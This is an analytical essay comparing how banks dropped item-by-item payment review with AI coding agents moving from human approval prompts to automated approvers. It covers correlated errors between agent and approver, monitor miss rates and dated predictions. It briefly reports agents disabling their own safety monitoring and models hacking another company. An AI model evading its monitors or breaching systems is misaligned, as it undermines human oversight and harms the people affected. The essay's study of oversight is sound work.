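Reviewing an agent's actions also delays its work, because an agent that stops for approval does nothing until somebody answers. Banks that inspected signatures had to pay clerks, but their customers did not wait any longer for checks to clear. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) predict in *Gradual Disempowerment* that companies with strict human oversight will fall behind competitors that hand more decisions to AI, perhaps until they can no longer compete. Anthropic reports 25 percent more pull requests from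 developers in auto mode, which fits this prediction, although those developers may have been more productive anyway. A manager who believes the figure will find it hard to justify keeping the approval prompts.

The change has also been much faster for AI agents. Nearly four decades passed between the first ERMA system and the late 1990s, when Bank of America no longer looked at individual checks. Anthropic's auto mode went from preview to default in about six months. Banks had to buy sorting machines, install terminals and wait for merchants to accept them, whereas Anthropic could change a default with a software update. This somewhat exaggerates the difference, because it compares one company's product with a whole industry, and many developers had already reduced their approval prompts.

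The speed leaves less time to learn from mistakes. The Rhode Island bank could compare forgery losses under its new system with years of losses under the old one. A company that adopts an agent this year has no such record, and the next model may arrive before the company has built one.

### What might push back

The claim that nothing stronger opposes these pressures is the easiest to attack. Kulveit and colleagues defend a much broader version of it. They argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government through many small handovers to AI, without any AI system seizing power. They call this gradual disempowerment, and they expect each handover to weaken resistance to the next. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying against laws that protect workers.

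In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. People also notice a change, argue about what it means, organize against it and sometimes reverse it. He finds it historically implausible that a society would slide toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition, as the scenarios describe.

The history of payments partly supports him. Congress capped cardholders' liability after banks had mailed out millions of unrequested cards, and the UK let banks hold a suspicious transfer for up to four business days. But the public seems to have hardly noticed when banks stopped inspecting signatures. Most customers could not see the change, and the few who found out did so by losing money. People will oppose a change in the way Jedlička describes only if they can see it and think it harms them. Developers could see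 that Claude Code had stopped asking for approval, but many of them had wanted it to.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay of rough notes, raises two other objections. The first is that because the change is gradual, people can respond to problems as they emerge, with a better understanding than they have now. The second is that if AI systems pursue human interests, handing decisions to them could be an improvement, since people are often selfish and incompetent. The essay's main claim is that convincing versions of the scenario either depend on misaligned AI (AI that pursues something other than what people want) or end with a few people holding power.

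Payment firms did respond to many problems as they emerged, because cardholders complained about purchases they had not made. Such complaints require someone to notice the harm and trace it. The claim about misalignment fits the record less well. Bank of America's fraud filters worked as designed, and a customer still bore the loss from an employee's forgeries. *Also very rough response*, a reply to the essay, argues more generally that gradual disempowerment doesn't require misalignment if an "aligned" system is roughly one that does what its developer wants and approves.

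### Why airliners still have two pilots

Commercial aviation has resisted similar pressure so far. Aircraft manufacturers proposed letting one pilot fly alone for long stretches of the cruise while the other slept. According to EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, the manufacturers argued that cockpits were already automated enough for this. Researchers working for the agency tested the idea with surveys, workshops and simulator experiments.

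In June 2025, the aviation news service AIN (2025) reported EASA's conclusion that, with current cockpits, equal safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". One pilot might fall ill, become drowsy or need the toilet while the other was asleep, and a pilot who has just woken up takes time to think clearly. A lone pilot also has nobody to cross-check their actions. EASA had already moved its decision on smaller crews from 2027 to 2030, as Goytia (2025) reported that January in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*.

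Several things protected the second pilot's role. A crash kills people and cannot be undone. European rules already required two pilots on large airliners, so manufacturers needed permission to change that. Pilots' unions also opposed removing the second pilot, according to Airport Technology. Check clerks had little comparable protection, and the users who answer permission prompts have little either.

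Who bears the burden of proof may matter most. Aircraft manufacturers have to show that one pilot is as safe as two, and EASA wants new cockpit technology to be proven first on flights that still have both. Under US check law, by contrast, a customer has to prove that a bank's automated procedure is unreasonable. Anthropic published evidence for auto mode, but it did not need anybody's approval before changing the default. Under a rule like the aviation one, it would have had to run the automated approver alongside attentive human reviewers and show that removing the reviewers did no harm.

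This is a counterexample to the claim that nothing can counteract cost and convenience. But while pilots set the autopilot's task, watch the flight and take over if necessary, they don't approve each of its movements. Aviation therefore suggests that a strong regulator can keep a capable person present, even where nobody approves each action.

### Did people lose a safeguard or gain a better one?

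One reading of the payment record, which we can call erosion, is that banks gave up a safeguard because it was expensive and tedious, and customers bore some of the resulting losses. The other, substitution, is that banks replaced a weak safeguard with a stronger one. A New York clerk who spent less than four seconds on each signature provided little protection.

The two readings fit different parts of the record. Card terminals and fraud scoring were substitutions, because the terminals checked small purchases that no bank employee had ever seen and the scoring gave Mellon's staff much better leads. The end of signature inspection was erosion for customers with a dishonest employee, because the new filters did not check for that kind of fraud. A bank can make both kinds of change at once. The useful test is whether the new safeguard checks for the faults that the old one caught.

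Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, gives reasons to doubt how effective the old safeguard of human review was. He collected 41 policy documents, including laws, bills and official guidance. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, some stress that people should use their discretion, and others demand "meaningful" oversight. He found little evidence that people can do what any of these policies require. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. When US judges overrule risk scores, they frequently do so to detain people who would have been released under the score, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly. Explaining how an algorithm works can even make people trust its mistakes more.

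He also cites contrary evidence, an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Pennsylvania corrected many of an algorithm's errors. He thinks requiring a human overseer gives false comfort, because it lets an agency adopt a bad algorithm and blame its staff when something goes wrong. But he doesn't conclude that governments should let algorithms decide alone. He would make agencies justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and wait for public approval before using it. In payment terms, this is system review before a system goes into service.

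Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, also criticizes rules that require a human, but for nearly the opposite reason. She points to evidence that automation works well in medicine, transportation, finance and other high-stakes fields, and is puzzled that lawmakers respond by adding people. In an earlier manuscript, which Crootof and colleagues quote, she would sometimes forbid people from intervening if they would make the result worse. Because human oversight is weak, Green would examine the algorithm more closely, whereas Lobel would put more trust in automation that works well. The payment record supports Lobel's view for card terminals and Green's for the fraud filters that replaced signature inspection.

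Both arguments focus on whether people catch mistakes. Crootof and colleagues list other reasons to involve a person, such as taking responsibility, treating the affected person with dignity, or slowing a process down. These different purposes explain why people can disagree about the same change. Auto mode's classifier clearly substituted for habitual clicking as a way to catch dangerous commands. But it cannot take responsibility for an action, and a developer who used to read every command loses both the memory of what the agent did and a pause in which to change their mind.

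Crootof and colleagues also warn against dividing work by what people and machines each do better. Engineers have drawn up lists of these strengths since 1951, when one list gave routine tasks to machines and improvisation to people. Dividing work this way ignores how the machine changes the person's task, which is the problem behind Bainbridge's "irony of automation". Yan's experiment also showed that a correct referral does not guarantee a good decision.

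### How agents differ from payments

#### Losses are harder to cap and reverse

The loss from a bad payment is usually limited to the amount paid. A forged $500 check loses somebody about $500, and repaying that amount compensates them. Banks can predict such losses, insure against some of them and spread the rest across millions of customers. An AI agent's action has no dollar amount that indicates how much harm it could do. A short command may delete temporary files or a company's only copy of its records. Money also can't undo some harms, such as the leak of a medical file.

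Crootof and colleagues note that people may object less to automation when someone can undo its mistakes. After a sudden stock market crash in 2010, regulators were able to reset the market, and exchanges now have tripwires that stop trading when algorithms behave oddly. But Crootof and colleagues add that companies also automate decisions they cannot easily correct, such as the removal of misinformation. Irreversible harm is therefore a good reason to keep a reviewer, but it may not lead a company to keep one.

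#### Fewer mistakes come to light

Disputed charges give banks plentiful feedback on their fraud models, though it is slow and incomplete. An AI agent's mistakes may produce no complaints. If an agent introduces a security flaw into a program, the owner may find out years later or never, and may not be able to tell which action caused it. Companies will therefore know less about how often their approvers make mistakes than banks know about how often their fraud models do.

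#### Actions vary more

A fraud model can learn from many similar payments, but an agent may run a command that nobody has written before, and whether that command is dangerous may depend on a file that the approver cannot see. Limits are also harder to write for agents. A bank can cap a payment at $5,000, but a developer cannot put a similar number on "damage to other people's work".

#### Agent and approver may share faults

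A fraudster and a bank's fraud model share no training, but an AI agent and its automated approver may come from the same company or have learned from similar text. The approver may then allow a bad action for the same reason the agent proposed it. Citibank's three reviewers had this problem too, but companies can change a procedure or retrain three people more easily than they can find an AI model that makes different mistakes from the agent's.

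Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the arithmetic. If two checkers each miss a share *p* of bad items, the share that both miss is

*p*² + *ρ* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

where *ρ* is the correlation between their mistakes. It is 0 if the mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. Auto mode's classifier missed 11 percent of dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. A second approver that also missed 11 percent, with unrelated mistakes, would reduce the misses to 1.2 percent. With a correlation of 0.56, they would fall only to 6.7 percent.

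The figure of 0.56 comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026). They asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to judge which of two answers was better, using 400 pairs with known results. Each model was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but the models made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their mistakes were unrelated. Judging answers is a different task from approving commands, so the correlation for approvers could be higher or lower.

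Choosing an approver from another company may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that mistakes overlap more between accurate models and between models from the same developer, which suggests that changing developers should help. But Hossain and colleagues found almost the same correlation between leading models from different companies (0.42) as among three of Google's Gemini models (0.40). Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on true and false claims, reading the models' internal activity instead of their answers. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation but did not always reduce the share of false claims that both models accepted. That share fell from 9.8 to 8.9 percent with one way of reading the activity and rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent with another. It also depended on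 each model's accuracy, and a less similar partner was not always more accurate.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. It warns that people will rely more on AI oversight just as the remaining mistakes become harder for them to see.

Companies can find some shared mistakes without waiting for a dispute. Gorbett and colleagues ask a model separately about two statements of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both has made a mistake, which a company can detect without knowing the right answer. If two models each accept both statements, they share an error. Companies could test an approver with similar pairs, such as "this command changes only the test files" and "this command changes other files". The method misses the error when a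 model accepts the false statement and rejects the true one, so it can't replace having people investigate a random sample.

AI agents can also interfere with their own monitoring, a problem with no close precedent in payments because a check cannot interfere with the clerk who inspects it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI found agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks.

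These differences don't make item-by-item review cheaper or more pleasant, so the forecast that it will decline still mostly holds. But they make it less certain that the decline will be as harmless as it often was in payments.

### A routine action and a catastrophic one

Under the cost rule, a review is worthwhile if it prevents more loss on average than it costs. The probabilities, losses and costs below are invented, but the catch rates for a quick click come from Anthropic's experiment.

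Suppose that one in 100 of an agent's edits to a project file is bad and that undoing a bad edit costs $20. A quick click on a permission prompt costs 50 cents of the developer's time and catches 14 percent of bad edits. A careful review costs $20.

Now suppose the agent wants to change a live customer database. One such change in 10,000 would destroy records worth $10 million. An automated approver catches 89 percent of the harmful changes, so the chance that a change is harmful and gets past it is about 1.1 in 100,000. A person who reviews with only a quick click catches about 5 percent of the harmful changes the approver missed.

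| | File edit | Database change |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss without human review | $0.20 | $110 |
| Average loss prevented by a quick click, which costs $0.50 | $0.03 | $5.50 |
| Share of harmful actions a $20 review must catch to pay for itself | Impossible | 18% |

The file edits aren't worth reviewing one by one, because even a perfect reviewer could save only 20 cents per edit. The database change is worth a careful review if the reviewer catches at least 18 percent of the harmful changes that the approver let through. A quick click would also save more than it costs here, but more than $100 of the average loss would remain.

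The catastrophic case is much more sensitive to the numbers. If the original chance of disaster were one in 100,000 instead of one in 10,000, the average loss would be $11, and the $20 review would cost more than it saved. A company would need records of hundreds of thousands of similar changes to tell those two rates apart. Banks process that many payments, but few companies make that many similar changes to a database.

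The company may also undercount the loss, as a bank does when it ignores its customers' losses. If the company has only $1 million in assets, it can lose no more than that, so its own average loss is again $11. It would skip the review even though its customers could lose the other $9 million.

The average loss is a poor guide when a single loss would end the company, because the company would have no later years to recover the money. A cautious company would review the change even if the average loss fell just short of justifying a review. Better still, it could first reduce the possible loss. With a tested backup that cut the damage from $10 million to $20,000, the average loss would be 22 cents and the change would hardly need a reviewer. A backup can't help if the agent sends the records to a stranger, so actions that disclose information need a stricter threshold than actions that delete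 it.

### Six predictions

The premises hold in a weaker form. Cost, speed and habit will probably end most item-by-item review of routine actions, but a regulator that has a clear rule and does not bear the burden of proof can keep people involved in dangerous ones. The following predictions are inferences from the payment record, and most include a date so that they can be tested against later events.

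1. **Thresholds will move toward harm that cannot be undone.** By the end of 2028, leading coding agents will by default ask a person mainly about actions that are hard to reverse, spend money or affect other people. Banks likewise kept inspecting signatures on their larger checks after they had stopped looking at most small ones. A leading agent that again asked before most ordinary commands, and kept that default for a year, would count against this prediction.

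2. **Routine purchases will move to mandates.** A customer who reorders printer cartridges every month has little reason to confirm each cart, just as mortgage customers stopped writing a check every month. The prediction doesn't extend to clothes or holidays, which many people enjoy choosing. It would fail if payment companies reported at the end of 2028 that customers still individually confirmed most of their agents' repeat purchases.

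3. **The legal standard of care will follow common practice.** The 1990 revision of check law rejected the Oregon ruling against a bank that had stopped inspecting small checks. Courts or legislatures will probably come to accept automated approval of routine actions in the same way, if most companies use it. They may go further. Crootof and colleagues discuss the argument that, once medical software is good enough, a doctor who departs from its advice could be liable for the result. By the same logic, a company could one day be careless for relying on tired people instead of a good classifier. One early ruling that demanded human approval would not refute the prediction, but such a ruling would if it still stood five years later and other courts had followed it.

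4. **After incidents, companies will mostly add limits and monitoring.** Citigroup's lasting remedies for its payment errors were largely automated ones. OpenAI's plans after its models hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, in 2026 were similar. According to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, it would isolate test environments, restrict internet access, control access to its models and spend more computing power on monitoring their reasoning. That response came before the prediction, so it illustrates the pattern without testing it. A real test would be the next serious incident at a large developer. If the developer restored human approval of each action and kept it for a year, the prediction would have failed there.

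5. **Human review will return after the action and often with another party.** Banks moved people from routine payments to fraud alerts and disputes, and left customers to read their statements. For agents, we should expect more people to review finished work, handle complaints and test the automated approver. Many will work for the customer or the injured party instead of the company that supplied the agent. It would count against this if, by the end of 2028, agents' work had grown greatly, most of it took effect without anyone reviewing the result, and companies employed no more people to handle complaints or test approvers than they do now.

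6. **Where rules require a human, many reviewers will approve almost everything.** Manufacturers Hanover had a clerk look at every check, but too quickly to detect forgeries. Companies may still want such a person, because liability often falls on whoever made the last decision. Crootof and colleagues use the term "liability sponge" for someone who absorbs the blame without being able to affect the outcome. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) likewise warns that the law can make scapegoats of people for failures outside their control. The EU's oversight requirements for high-risk AI will offer a test once they apply in December 2027. Auditors could plant harmful cases among the ordinary ones, as Anthropic's vendor did. If reviewers at most of the audited companies caught more than half of the planted cases without rejecting many harmless ones, this prediction would be wrong.
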